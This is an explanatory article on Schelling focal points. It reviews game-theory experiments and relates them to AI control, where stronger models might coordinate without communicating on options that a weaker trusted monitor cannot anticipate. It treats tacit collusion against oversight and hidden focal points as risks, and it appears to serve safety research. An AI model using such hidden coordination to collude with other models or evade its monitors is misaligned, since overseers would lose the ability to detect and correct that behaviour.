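# Focal points that only more capable AI models can find, and the risk for AI control

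## What is a focal point, and why would one that only strong models can see matter?

A focal point is an option that players who cannot communicate tend to converge on because it stands out to them. It is also called a Schelling point, after the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the idea in a 1960 book. AI safety researchers study focal points because AI models might use them to coordinate without communicating, and the weaker models that some safety plans use as monitors might not anticipate this.

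In the standard example, two strangers must meet somewhere in New York City. They have not been told where to meet or agreed on a place, and they cannot communicate. Each knows only that the other faces the same problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes putting this problem to an informal sample of people around New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when asked for a time of day, nearly all chose noon.

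Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central because of who they were, not because it is a better place to stand than the Public Library. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling recalled that many of them were students, at a time when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples needed somewhere to meet, and they used the clock at the station's information desk.

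Game theorists call this kind of problem a coordination game: each player does better by making the same choice as the other. In a pure coordination game matching is all that counts. Each player gets 1 if the two choices agree and 0 if they do not, whichever option they agree on. With three possible meeting places the payoffs look like this, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Grand Central | Times Square | Public Library |
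|--|--|--|--|
| Grand Central | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Times Square | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Public Library | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player could gain by switching alone. Both players going to Grand Central is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to Times Square alone would get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Both going to Times Square is also an equilibrium, as is both going to the library. A pure coordination game with n options has n equilibria of this sort, all worth the same to both players.

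That makes it hard to predict what the players will do. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) sets out the usual reason for expecting a Nash equilibrium, which is that if everybody believed any other forecast, at least one player would want to depart from it. This argument gives a single prediction if the game has only one equilibrium, but if there are several, it rules out all other outcomes without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

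Unequal payoffs do not always help people reach the better outcome. In one of Myerson's examples, two people each decide whether to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. But a player who expects the other to be aggressive gets 20 by being aggressive too and 0 by being friendly. Both outcomes are equilibria, and people who expect the bad one have good reason to keep playing it.

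When the payoffs are equal, they give players no basis for choosing one option over another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that players who ignore what the options are called can only choose uniformly at random, which produces a match with probability 1/n. This is also the best result a player can guarantee against any partner. If two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, an example from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), random choices would match one time in a hundred. People do far better because they gravitate to numbers such as 1, 50 and 100. When Schelling let respondents name any positive number, two-fifths of them wrote 1.

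So people also rely on salience, the quality of standing out from the other options for reasons other than payoff. Later researchers have tried to distinguish several kinds of salience. According to Myerson, anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and once each expects the other to play it, playing it is rational.

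Aharon and colleagues formalize this by giving each player a salience function, which assigns a score to every equilibrium. They define a focal point as an equilibrium with the highest score. Two players with the same function and a single top-scoring equilibrium will both choose it, but players with different functions may have no focal point in common. For example, if there are two options and each player finds a different one salient, they will choose differently every time, however sensible they are.

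### Measuring how well players converge

The match rate is the chance that two independent players choose the same option. Ballestero and colleagues call it the agreement rate, and Aharon and colleagues use an older name, the coordination index.

Suppose that n players answer a question and that m_j of them choose option j. Draw one player at random. The chance that this player chose option j is m_j/n. Now draw a second player from the n − 1 who remain. If the first chose j, then m_j − 1 of the remaining players also chose it, so the chance of a match is (m_j − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all the options gives

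match rate = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options, the top of the fraction is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, the bottom is 10 × 9 = 90, and the match rate is 0.40. The lone player adds nothing because nobody else chose the same option. The rate is well below the 60% of players who chose the most popular option, since a match needs two of them. Subtracting 1 in each product prevents players from being matched with themselves. Without this correction, the rate would be 0.46. The correction matters most when the sample is small.

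The meaning of a match rate of 0.40 depends on the number of options, so the normalised form multiplies the match rate by that number. Random choice among k options gives a match rate of about 1/k, so it scores about 1 whatever k is, and perfect agreement scores k. The ten players above score 1.2 if they had three options, which is hardly better than chance. If there were ten options and seven went unpicked, the same answers would score 4.

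Aharon and colleagues give a real example, using answers that earlier experimenters collected from people in Nottingham who chose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who simply picked one scored 1.20, a match rate of 0.24 compared with 0.20 by chance. People who earned a reward only if they matched a partner mostly chose Florida, and they scored 2.88, a match rate of about 0.58.

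An open question such as "name any city in the world" has no fixed list of options, so researchers have to use the plain match rate. Ballestero and colleagues asked twelve such questions. People trying to match a partner succeeded 31% of the time, while pairs of copies of the same language model matched 72% of the time on average.

The match rate can also be measured between two groups, by drawing one player from each. Suppose a second group of ten splits 1, 3 and 6 over the three options, the mirror image of the first. Each group has a match rate of 0.40 within itself. Of the 100 possible pairs across the groups, only 1 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21 agree, a rate of 0.21. Random choice would give one in three. So players can match members of their own group more often than random choice would, and still match outsiders less often.

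### The worry for AI control

AI control is the design of safeguards that should hold even if an AI model works against them. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to a 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues. One such safeguard is a trusted monitor, a model that overseers believe is not working against them and use to check another, usually stronger, model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists watching smarter, untrusted systems with a mixture of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" as a research frontier.

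Developers give the job of overseeing to the weaker model because they have no dependable way to confirm that a strong model is harmless. For a weak model, they can use a cruder argument, which is that its intentions matter less if tests show it is bad at the planning and concealment it would need to work against its overseers. People have often had longer to study the weaker model, too. These reasons justify only limited trust, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* counts the unverified alignment of AI overseers (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) as a core research gap.

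The arrangement has a drawback, which one of Schelling's asides illustrates. Schelling suggested that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might naturally go to the centre to find each other. If the area had an irregular shape, only someone "versed in mathematics" would expect to meet a partner at its centre of gravity. Two mathematicians could therefore meet there without communicating, while a layman who wanted to get there first would not know where to wait.

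Put strong AI models in the place of the mathematicians and a weaker monitor in the place of the layman, and that is the worry. Models that coordinate through a focal point send no message, so there is no message for the monitor to read. To anticipate them it would have to work out for itself what the stronger models were going to find obvious. The worry combines four claims:

1. Coordination without communication rises with capability.
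2. Strong models share focal points with one another.
3. Weaker models cannot anticipate those focal points.
4. Models would use them against oversight.

If coordination rises with capability, the problem gets worse with each generation of models. There is some reason to expect this, since finding a point like the centre of gravity takes skill. But much of what stands out to a player depends on habit, and Tan and colleagues note that salience need not grow with capability. Even if strong models match one another no more often than weak ones do, they might match on different options, which would make them harder to monitor.

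Whether strong models share focal points probably depends on which models they are. Copies of one model have the same training, so the same things should stand out to them. Models from different companies may have no common focal point, according to Aharon and colleagues. If only copies converge, the concern would be limited to cases where one model runs many times over. That would still include many cases, because deployments now run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, according to Tan and colleagues.

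The case for a blind spot depends on whether a weaker model can predict what a stronger one will choose. A monitor may predict correctly even if it would choose differently itself. For example, someone who would never think of the centre of gravity unprompted might well guess it after learning that the two people choosing are mathematicians. A low match rate between a weak model and a strong one, each choosing for itself, therefore does not establish that the weak one is blind. The test has to ask the weaker model what the stronger one will choose. If the strong models' focal point is as plain as the number 1, a weaker model needs no special insight to find it.

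The remaining claim is about how models will behave, and their ability to find focal points tells us little about that. Schelling's respondents wanted to meet, and nobody stood to lose if they did. Focal points threaten oversight only when models use them for tacit collusion, which is coordination against a third party's interest without an explicit agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists undesirable collusion between agents as a risk, and in 2026 AI agents passed task information to one another in places where their developers had not meant them to write. But what a model does with a focal point depends on its training and instructions as well as its skill, so a model could be excellent at finding focal points and never use them against anybody.

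## How do people find a focal point without communicating?

Schelling's respondents matched far more often than they would have by chance, but their answers alone don't show how. They may have relied on habits they assumed the other person shared, or looked for a rule that would lead them both to the same place. An observer who wants to predict where two people will meet needs to know which method they use, because the observer may share their habits without being able to work out the same rules.

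### Three ways for a year to stand out

An option has primary salience for a player if they would pick it with no reason to match anyone. For example, a student told to "write down any year" might write the year they were born.

Now suppose the student has to write the same year as a stranger. The student's own year of birth is a poor choice unless the stranger is the same age. The student could instead guess what the stranger would write without much thought. If the student expects most people to write the current year out of habit, the current year has secondary salience.

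The other approach is to look for a rule that would lead both people to the same answer if they followed it. "Write your year of birth" fails because two people can follow it and write different years. "Write a round number" leaves a choice between 1900 and 2000. "Write the current year" works because everyone who follows it gives the same answer. An option that such a rule singles out has Schelling salience. The current year would have it even if nobody were in the habit of writing that year.

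In this example both approaches lead to the same answer, which is what makes them hard to tell apart in an experiment. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put questions of this kind to two groups of people. They told the first group to respond in any way they wished. They paired each member of the second group at random with somebody else in the room, whose identity that person would never learn, and offered a reward for giving the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the leading answers to four of the questions:

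| Instruction | Free to pick | Trying to match |
|--|--|--|
| Write down any year | 1971 (8.0%), 1990 (6.8%), 2000 (6.8%), 1968 (5.7%) | 1990 (61.1%), 2000 (11.1%), 1969 (5.6%) |
| Name any flower | Rose (35.2%), daffodil (13.6%), daisy (10.2%), tulip (9.1%) | Rose (66.7%), daisy (13.3%), daffodil (6.7%) |
| Write down any colour | Blue (38.6%), red (33.0%), green (12.5%) | Red (58.9%), blue (27.8%) |
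| Write down any positive number | 7 (11.4%), 2 (10.2%), 10 (5.7%), 1 (4.5%) | 1 (40.0%), 7 (14.4%), 10 (13.3%), 2 (11.1%) |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if the first group had 88 people and the second had 90. On that assumption, the match rate for the year was at least 0.38 among people trying to match and at most about 0.05 among those free to pick. The most common answer among the free pickers, 1971, is probably the birth year of many of them, and it is not among the other group's leading answers.

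The flower question is the least informative of the four, because the rose came first in both groups and any of the three kinds of salience could explain that. The colour and number questions are more informative. People who were free to pick any colour slightly preferred blue, but those trying to match chose red by about two to one. Hardly anyone wrote 1 when free to write any number, but 40% did when they needed to match. A player who knew what the free pickers had written, and wanted to match one of them, would have chosen blue and 7.

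So people trying to match were doing something other than reporting their own favourites. They may have been following a rule such as "write the first number", or they may have believed, wrongly, that most people would write 1 or choose red without thinking. That mistake would be easy to make about colours, since blue's lead among the free pickers was only about five people. Telling these explanations apart requires a third group, asked to guess what the free pickers chose.

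### Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning

It is not obvious why salience should influence a rational player at all. Geurts sets out a 1989 argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Suppose the same option stands out to both players, and both know that it does. That alone gives neither of them a reason to choose it. The only good reason for a player to choose it is a belief that the other player will, but the other player needs the same belief about the first, so the reasoning never ends. Geurts answers that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict. People do not reason without limit, and it is sensible for each player to take the other's limits into account.

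Cognitive hierarchy theory builds on those limits. It starts with level-0 players, who pick what appeals to them without reasoning about anyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses whatever is most likely to match. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on. In one version, called level-k theory, players respond only to the level directly below their own, while in others they respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.

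Suppose two people must choose the same item from chocolate, vanilla, strawberry and cod, and level-0 players choose these 45%, 30%, 20% and 5% of the time. A level-1 player who knows this has a 45% chance of matching a level-0 partner with chocolate and a smaller chance with anything else, so level 1 chooses chocolate. A level-2 player expects a partner at level 1, or perhaps level 0, and chocolate is the best choice in both cases. The same argument applies at every higher level.

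Only a small amount of reasoning is needed to turn a modest shared preference into a strong focal point. Two level-0 players in this example match about 34% of the time. If a fifth of the players are at level 0 and everyone else is at level 1 or above, the match rate is

0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2² × 0.335 ≈ 0.80

The first term covers pairs where both players reason, the second pairs where only one does, and the third pairs where neither does.

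In team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" The player looks for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, then carries out their own part. This avoids Gilbert's regress, because the player does not start by predicting what the partner will do.

In the example, a promising rule is "choose the odd one out", which gives cod. The rule "choose the most popular" would lead a team reasoner to chocolate if everyone agreed that chocolate was the most popular. But if 60% of players think it is chocolate and 40% think it is vanilla, two players who follow that rule match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If everyone can see that cod is the odd one out, two players who choose the odd one out always match. Team reasoning then predicts that people will converge on cod, even though almost nobody would pick it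 for its own sake, while cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that they will not.

This flexibility is also a weakness in the theory, because researchers can often think of a rule that would have produced the choice they observed. To test team reasoning, an experimenter has to establish in advance which rule the players are likely to find best, or use payoffs that determine which rule is best.

Payoffs can create a focal point even when the options have no meaningful names. Suppose two players each get 10 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 9 if both choose C, and nothing otherwise. They see the options in a random order and without the letters, so they can't tell A from B. C stands out only because it is worth slightly less.

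In cognitive hierarchy theory, if level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player expects 10/3 from A or B and only 9/3 from C, so they choose A or B. A level-2 player expects their partner to choose A or B with equal probability, so they expect 5 from either option and nothing from C. Players at higher levels don't choose C either. The players match half the time and earn 5 on average.

A team reasoner notices that the pair has no way to agree on A over B. The best rule they could follow for those two options is "choose one of the 10s", which yields 5 on average because they would match only half the time, while "choose the 9" yields 9. Team reasoning therefore predicts that both players will choose C, although matching on either A or B would leave both better off.

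### The tests in Amsterdam and Nottingham

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two theories by adding the group that the 1994 experiment lacked. Some people were told to pick an option, others to guess what a picker would choose, and the rest to coordinate with a partner who had the same task. Robert Sugden, who helped develop the theory of team reasoning, co-wrote both studies.

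If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, the option that most guessers choose should also be the one that most coordinators choose, even if both groups are wrong about what pickers prefer. This is because a guesser tries to match a level-0 player, as a level-1 coordinator does, and higher-level coordinators arrive at the same answer. Coordinators who use team reasoning can choose differently from guessers. In the example above, pickers and guessers would both favour chocolate, while coordinators would favour cod.

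The experiment in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, and the one in Nottingham supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

In light of questionnaires they also collected, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that players' reasoning depends on the context of the decision. On this view, most people can reason in either way, and the setting influences which one they use. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and comparing two separate experiments cannot establish which feature of the setting caused the difference.

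Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested team reasoning against a simpler account, in which each player assumes that the partner chooses uniformly at random and responds to that. They designed new games in which the two accounts predicted different choices, and the results were inconsistent with the simpler one. This counts against the version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose at random, but not the version in which they follow primary salience, as in the example with chocolate and cod.

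Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied when people use each kind of reasoning. Their games, like the one with A, B and C, had two equilibria that were equivalent to each other and a third that was always the best choice for a team. Level-k theory predicted the third in some games but not in others. People were more likely to reason as a team if the third equilibrium divided the payoffs more equally than the other two, and less likely if both players would have earned more at either of the others.

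The game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9 falls into the second category. It separates the theories most clearly, but people find team reasoning hard to accept in it, perhaps because they would have to pass over an option that is visibly worth more. Human players evidently do not use the same method in every game, so a theory that fits their choices well in one game may not fit them in another.

### Precedent

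Most coordination problems people face resemble ones they have already solved, so they can do what worked before. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of social conventions on this in his 1969 book *Convention*. He treated precedent as a form of salience, in which an option stands out because people saw it chosen last time.

Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* discusses Lewis's main example. The telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, once cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. If both people tried to call back, each would find the line engaged, and if both waited, they would stay disconnected. The convention was that the original caller called back. Residents could remember that this had always worked, and could expect the other person to remember it too. Each then had a reason to follow the convention, and by following it they gave everyone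 further evidence that people did.

On Lewis's account, it is enough that each person has seen cases that fit the pattern and expects the other to have seen some too. They don't need to remember the same calls. Two strangers driving toward each other in the United States both keep to the right, although they may never have seen any of the same cars. How the pattern began doesn't matter either, so people could follow it even if the first few successes were luck.

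Players who follow a precedent have to agree on what counts as doing the same thing again, because no two situations are exactly alike. Suppose that yesterday Ann called Bob, the line went dead, and Ann called back. Today Bob calls Ann and they are cut off. Bob should call back if the rule is "the original caller calls back", but Ann should if the rule is "Ann calls back". Both rules correctly describe how they reconnected yesterday. A longer history helps, because if Bob had also called back after some of his own calls were cut off, only the first rule would fit every case.

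Even a long history fits many patterns. Sugden points out that every past call in Oberlin was also consistent with "the caller calls back until today, and waits from now on". Nobody would think of following that rule. Lewis explains that people find some analogies natural, ignore the others, and mostly agree on which are natural. Sugden observes that Lewis relies on this as a fact about human beings and does not try to prove that it is rational. Players who noticed different features of the same events might take different precedents from them.

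### Players who differ in reasoning ability

The theories disagree about how much differences in reasoning ability matter. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, they matter little. In the example with chocolate and cod, players at level 1 and level 10 give the same answer. The first step of reasoning raises the match rate a great deal, but further steps add nothing in a pure coordination game with a clear favourite. A weak reasoner who knows what level-0 players like can predict a strong reasoner's choice.

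The weak reasoner still needs to know which unreflective preferences the strong players share, or believe they share. If these differ from an outsider's own, the strong players will converge on a different option, and the outsider could be wrong every time without being any worse at reasoning. The outsider would need to learn the other group's habits.

Ability can matter more in team reasoning, because a player can only follow a rule they can find. Schelling's mathematicians could meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area, where a layman could not join them. But a good team reasoner also considers who their partner is, so someone who expects to be paired with a layman should look for a landmark.

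The size of this effect depends on how many of the players are strong. Suppose that a simple rule, which anyone can use, produces a match 60% of the time. A harder rule always works between two strong players, but it never matches a strong player with a weak one. Weak players go on using the simple rule among themselves. If s is the share of strong players and partners meet at random, adopting the harder rule gives an overall match rate of

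s² + 0.6(1 − s)²

This is greater than 0.6 only if s is above three quarters. So in a mixed population, players who reason as a team should often keep to the simple rule, which weak players can easily anticipate. Strong players have more reason to use a hard rule when they expect to meet only each other. A weak observer who only watches does not affect this choice, because the players lose nothing when the observer fails to find the rule.

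Precedent depends more on experience than on either kind of reasoning. A child in Oberlin who had seen a few calls cut off would have known who was supposed to call back, while a brilliant visitor on their first day in town would have had to guess.

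## Can a focal point be visible to some players and hidden from others?

Schelling's layman could not go to the centre of gravity because the idea never occurred to him. In a 1993 paper, *Variable Universe Games*, the Oxford economist Michael Bacharach built a theory of focal points on such differences in what occurs to players. In ordinary game theory, every player has a fixed list of options, but in Bacharach's variable frame theory the options depend on how a player describes the situation, so two people looking at the same objects may choose from different lists.

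### Variable frame theory

A frame is the set of features a player uses to describe the options and tell them apart. In *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, Bacharach and Stahl (1997) explain the theory with a row of bottles, one shaped for hock, a German white wine, and the rest for claret. Two players each choose a bottle without communicating, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match. Suppose there are ten bottles.

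A feature belongs to a player's frame only if the player thinks about it while choosing. People ignore most of what they could see, so a visible feature may still be outside a player's frame.

The frame then determines the options. A player who ignores shape can only pick a bottle at random. One who thinks about shape can also choose the hock bottle, or pick at random among the claret bottles. The idea is that a player needs some description that singles out an object before they can choose it deliberately. If both players think about shape, their chances of matching are:

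| | Hock bottle | Any claret bottle | Any bottle |
|--|--|--|--|
| Hock bottle | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Any claret bottle | 0 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| Any bottle | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Each entry on the diagonal is an equilibrium. Bacharach also assumes payoff dominance, meaning that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for both of them. Here they both choose the hock bottle because it is rare. Two players who pick at random from the same group of c objects match with probability 1/c, so they are certain to match when the group has only one object.

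A player must also consider the partner's frame. The availability of a feature is the chance that a player notices it. Only a player who has noticed the shapes can ask whether the partner has noticed them too, because asking requires thinking about shape. In the theory, players can therefore imagine partners who notice less than they do, but not partners who notice more.

In the game with the bottles, a player who notices the odd bottle does best to choose it whenever the availability of shape is above zero. Suppose the partner notices shape with probability v and otherwise picks at random. Choosing the hock bottle then gives a match with probability v + (1 − v)/10, and choosing a claret bottle gives one with probability (1 − v)/10. The player risks nothing by choosing the hock bottle, because a partner who missed the difference is as likely to pick that bottle as any other.

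Some features make every object unique. If each bottle had its own colour, the players could match by both choosing "the blue one" or both choosing "the green one", but colour alone would give them no reason to prefer either. Bacharach's rule of symmetry disqualification excludes such options. The hock bottle remains an option because it is still the only one of its shape.

Bacharach and Stahl also combine frames with cognitive hierarchy theory, and find that players can coordinate on a focal point without being fully rational. Suppose there are one hock bottle and nine claret bottles. Half of the unreflective players see only two kinds of bottle and pick a kind at random, while the other half see ten different bottles and pick one at random. The hock bottle gets 30% of their choices and each claret bottle about 8%. A player who notices the shapes and reasons one step further will choose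 the hock bottle every time.

### A prime number in a list

The bottles are an easy case because players who miss the odd one have nothing better to do than pick at random. Often they have focal points of their own. Suppose two players must choose the same number from this list, which both see in the same order:

2021, 2047, 2049, 2027, 2033

Only 2027 is prime. A player can check that it is by dividing it by each of the fourteen primes up to 43. But many players will never think of primes. Suppose they go by position instead, and split evenly between the first number and the last. There are then m = 2 obvious options.

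Consider a player who has noticed the prime and expects everyone else who notices it to choose it. If the partner notices with probability v, choosing 2027 gives a match with probability v. Choosing one of the obvious options only matches a partner who missed the prime and picked that same option, which has probability (1 − v)/m. So 2027 is the better reply when

v > (1 − v)/m, which means v > 1/(m + 1)

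With two obvious options, v has to exceed 1/3.

The noticers could also ignore what they have noticed. If everyone used the obvious options, any two players would match with probability 1/m. Choosing 2027 does better than this convention for the noticers when

v > 1/m

With two obvious options, v has to exceed 1/2. The table gives a noticer's chance of matching at three levels of availability:

| Chance that the partner notices | Choose 2027, as other noticers do | Switch alone to the first or last number | Everyone uses the first or last number |
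|--|--|--|--|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At 0.4, the noticers can get stuck on 2027 because none of them gains by abandoning it alone, even though all would do better if they abandoned it together. At 0.6, they gain by choosing 2027, but only if they expect one another to do so. A noticer who chose it while everyone else chose the obvious options would never match anyone.

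Noticers' gains can leave other players worse off. When 60% of players notice the prime, those who miss it match only 20% of the time, compared with 50% under the convention. As with the harder rule in the previous section, the match rate for the whole population rises only if enough players can find the hidden option, which here means more than two thirds of them.

Both thresholds depend on how well players can do without the hidden option. With nine obvious options, the thresholds fall to 1/10 and 1/9. With a single obvious option that everybody uses, they rise to 1/2 and 1, so the prime can never beat that option. But players who also wanted to keep a third party from predicting their choices might still use the prime.

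It also matters whether both players see the list in the same order. If the numbers were shuffled separately for each player, the choices of those who picked by position would be spread evenly over all five numbers. The prime would then be like the hock bottle, and a player who notices that it is prime should choose it, however unlikely their partner is to notice.

### Do people take account of what others may miss?

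Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) tested the theory with coordination games in which people chose among objects that varied in size, shape and colour. In some, called trade-off games, one group had fewer objects but was harder to notice than another. The theory predicts that players will weigh rarity against availability instead of always choosing the rarest object.

According to Bacharach and Stahl, the experiment gave considerable support to the general approach, but the evidence for its assumptions about rationality was mixed. They thought experiments gave poor support to payoff dominance and symmetry disqualification, which is one reason they developed a version of the theory without them. Bacharach invented the theory and co-wrote both papers, so this is a fairly candid assessment.

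Bacharach and Bernasconi also found evidence of a "noticer bias", in which people who have thought of a feature overestimate the chance that others have thought of it. This bias could lead players to choose a hidden focal point too readily. In the list example, suppose that 30% of players notice the prime, but a noticer gives this group twice the weight it deserves. The noticer then estimates the share as 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46, which is above the threshold of 1/3, and chooses 2027. Because the true share is below the threshold, one of the obvious numbers would have been better.

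Whether a player notices that an object is small or red depends mostly on whether size or colour comes to mind. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested a focal point that players have to work out. They used a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector lay between the two black ones, and the other two white sectors lay side by side. Each player received 20 shekels, about $5, if the second player chose the same sector as the first.

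The experimenters marked the first player's choice on the inside of a two-layered disk, then turned the disk at random and sometimes flipped it over before showing it to the second player. The players therefore could not coordinate on positions such as "the top one" or "the black one on the left". A player who saw only colours could do no better than pick one of the two black sectors, which matched half the time if the partner did the same. A player who combined colour with the circular layout could see that the white sector between the black ones was unique. If both players saw this, they could match every time.

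With two black sectors as the obvious options, the thresholds are again 1/3 and 1/2. Blume and Gneezy estimated how many people could find the distinct sector by having some participants play against themselves. These participants chose a sector, saw the disk again after the random turn and flip, and earned the reward if they chose the same sector again, so they had no reason to worry about what a partner might miss.

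The first choices at the Technion in Israel, with a different group of 30 people in each condition, were as follows:

| | Chose the distinct sector with a stranger | Chose it when playing against themselves |
|--|--|--|
| Black sectors separated | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Black sectors side by side | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

The paper's raw data list 18 people, not 17, in the top right cell, a discrepancy too small to matter. In the bottom row's version, the two black sectors touched, and the distinct sector was the white one opposite them. Fewer people found it.

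If we measure availability by how people played against themselves, v was about 0.57 when the black sectors were separated, which is above both thresholds. People who could find the distinct sector should then have chosen it with a stranger, and it seems that many did but some held back. When the black sectors were side by side, v was about 0.27, below both thresholds. Someone who noticed the distinct sector and knew v was this low should have chosen black, and only four of 30 people chose the distinct sector.

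Variable frame theory predicts the gap between the two columns, but with groups this small the gap is weak evidence. When the black sectors were separated, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Including 80 people who played the same game with strangers in San Diego, 18 of whom chose the distinct sector, makes the gap highly significant, but they came from a different student population and played for different stakes. When the black sectors were side by side, the gap was not significant.

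In another session at the Technion, thirty people each chose twice with a stranger and then twice in a game against themselves, without learning any results in between. They picked the distinct sector in 20 of their 60 choices with strangers and 30 of 60 against themselves.

Besides removing doubt about the partner, however, playing against oneself may prompt the insight itself, because it makes a player consider the disk from both sides. In the group that began by playing against themselves with the black sectors separated, 24 of 30 later chose the distinct sector with a stranger, more than had chosen it at the start, even though they had received no feedback. So results from playing against oneself probably overstate how many people would have noticed the sector in a game with a stranger, and this probably explains some of the gap in the table.

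### Learning that the partner is likely to notice

Blume and Gneezy then changed what players could infer about each other. In San Diego, they let one member of each pair choose between playing for $10 with the separated disk and taking $6 for certain. Two players who each picked a black sector would match half the time, for an expected $5 each. So a partner who turned down the $6 had probably seen a way to do better.

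Of 77 people who knew that their partner had this choice, 45 picked the distinct sector, compared with 18 of the 80 who played without knowing about it. The disk and the reward were the same for both groups, so knowing about the partner's choice made a large difference. This knowledge may have changed people's beliefs about what the partner had noticed, or prompted them to look at the disk again and wonder why anyone would give up $6.

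The people who had the choice did less well. Of the 77 whose partners knew about the offer, 41 turned down the money, but only 24 of those picked the distinct sector, while 15 picked black. Picking the distinct sector would have matched 45 of the 77 partners, for an expected $5.84, so even the people who understood the game did slightly worse on average than if they had taken the money.

In another session, all 100 people could choose between the five-sector disk and a simpler game with two identical sectors. Of the 34 who chose the disk, 27 picked the distinct sector, so v was about 0.79 in this self-selected group. According to Blume and Gneezy, Schelling had doubts about mathematical focal points because he thought a player would need to be a mathematician and also regard the partner as one. They agree that both conditions matter, but find that a group can meet them when its members choose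 to join it.

People in the larger group could know that such a point existed without being able to find it. Blume and Gneezy note that a player can know that one sector is distinct, and that others may know which one, without knowing which one it is. Such an observer is better off than the players in Bacharach's theory who never suspect that they are missing anything.

### Knowledge can multiply focal points

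The list of numbers seemed to reward knowledge, because a player who thought of primes found a unique option. But a player who knows more will find other unique options in the same list:

- 2021 is 43 × 47, the product of two consecutive primes.
- 2047 is 2¹¹ − 1, the largest number that eleven binary digits can express.
- 2049 is the only multiple of 3.
- 2033 is the middle number when the five are put in order of size.

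2027 is the only prime on the list, so every number is now special in some way. Two players who knew all these facts and had no way to rank them would match one time in five. They would do better if neither had heard of primes and both used the first or last number.

This changes the thresholds. Suppose that noticers find r unusual options in addition to the m obvious ones, and split evenly over the unusual ones because they can't rank them. Choosing an unusual option then gives a match with probability v/r. This is the better reply when v > r/(m + r), and it beats the convention when v > r/m. If 2027 and 2047 are equally striking to noticers and there are two obvious options, the first condition requires v > 1/2. The second requires v > 1, which is impossible, so the unusual options would be no better than the obvious ones even if every player were a noticer.

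Symmetry disqualification doesn't solve this problem. It rules out the ten colours because none stands out more than the others, but a single red bottle among bottles in various shades of green would still rival the hock bottle, because the red bottle would stand out by colour and the hock bottle by shape.

The players need a shared way to rank the features, and availability can provide one. Someone who recognises 2047 as 2¹¹ − 1 almost certainly knows about primes too. If that player thinks 80% of partners will look for primes and only 30% for powers of two, the prime 2027 is the better choice, and the extra knowledge does no harm. But the ranking may depend on the player's background. A programmer may recognise 2047 at a glance but need several minutes to check that 2027 is prime, while a number theorist may think of primes first. If each assumes the other is like them, they will choose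 different numbers.

More knowledge therefore helps players coordinate when it reveals one option that stands out, or a shared ranking, and each player expects the other to have seen it too. It hurts when it adds competing options that the players rank differently, or when only one player has the knowledge.

In *The Doors of Perception*, Charness and Sontuoso (2023) measured how much worse players do when one has more to consider than the other. In each of ten games, 108 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw three coloured shapes in a column and tried to choose the same one as a partner. For example, the column might contain, from top to bottom, a turquoise diamond, a cyan diamond and a turquoise pentagon. The turquoise diamond stands out because it is at the top, the cyan diamond because of its colour, and the pentagon because of its shape.

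Before choosing, half of the participants estimated how likely it was that others had noticed the colours, the shapes and the order. The questions ensured that these participants had all three features in mind, without giving them any new information about the objects. They knew that their partners did not get the questions.

Charness and Sontuoso calculated match rates from the choices people made. Two people who had not seen the questions would have matched 50.2% of the time. If one of them had seen the questions, the rate fell to 44.6%, and it was lower in all six sessions. The questions seem to have drawn attention mainly to the objects' order, since 50% of the choices by people who answered them were the top object, compared with 40% for those who did not.

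That is evidence that unequal awareness does harm. Charness and Sontuoso did not pair two people who had both seen the questions, so the experiment can't show whether shared awareness would have raised or lowered the match rate. Either seems possible with three rival features.

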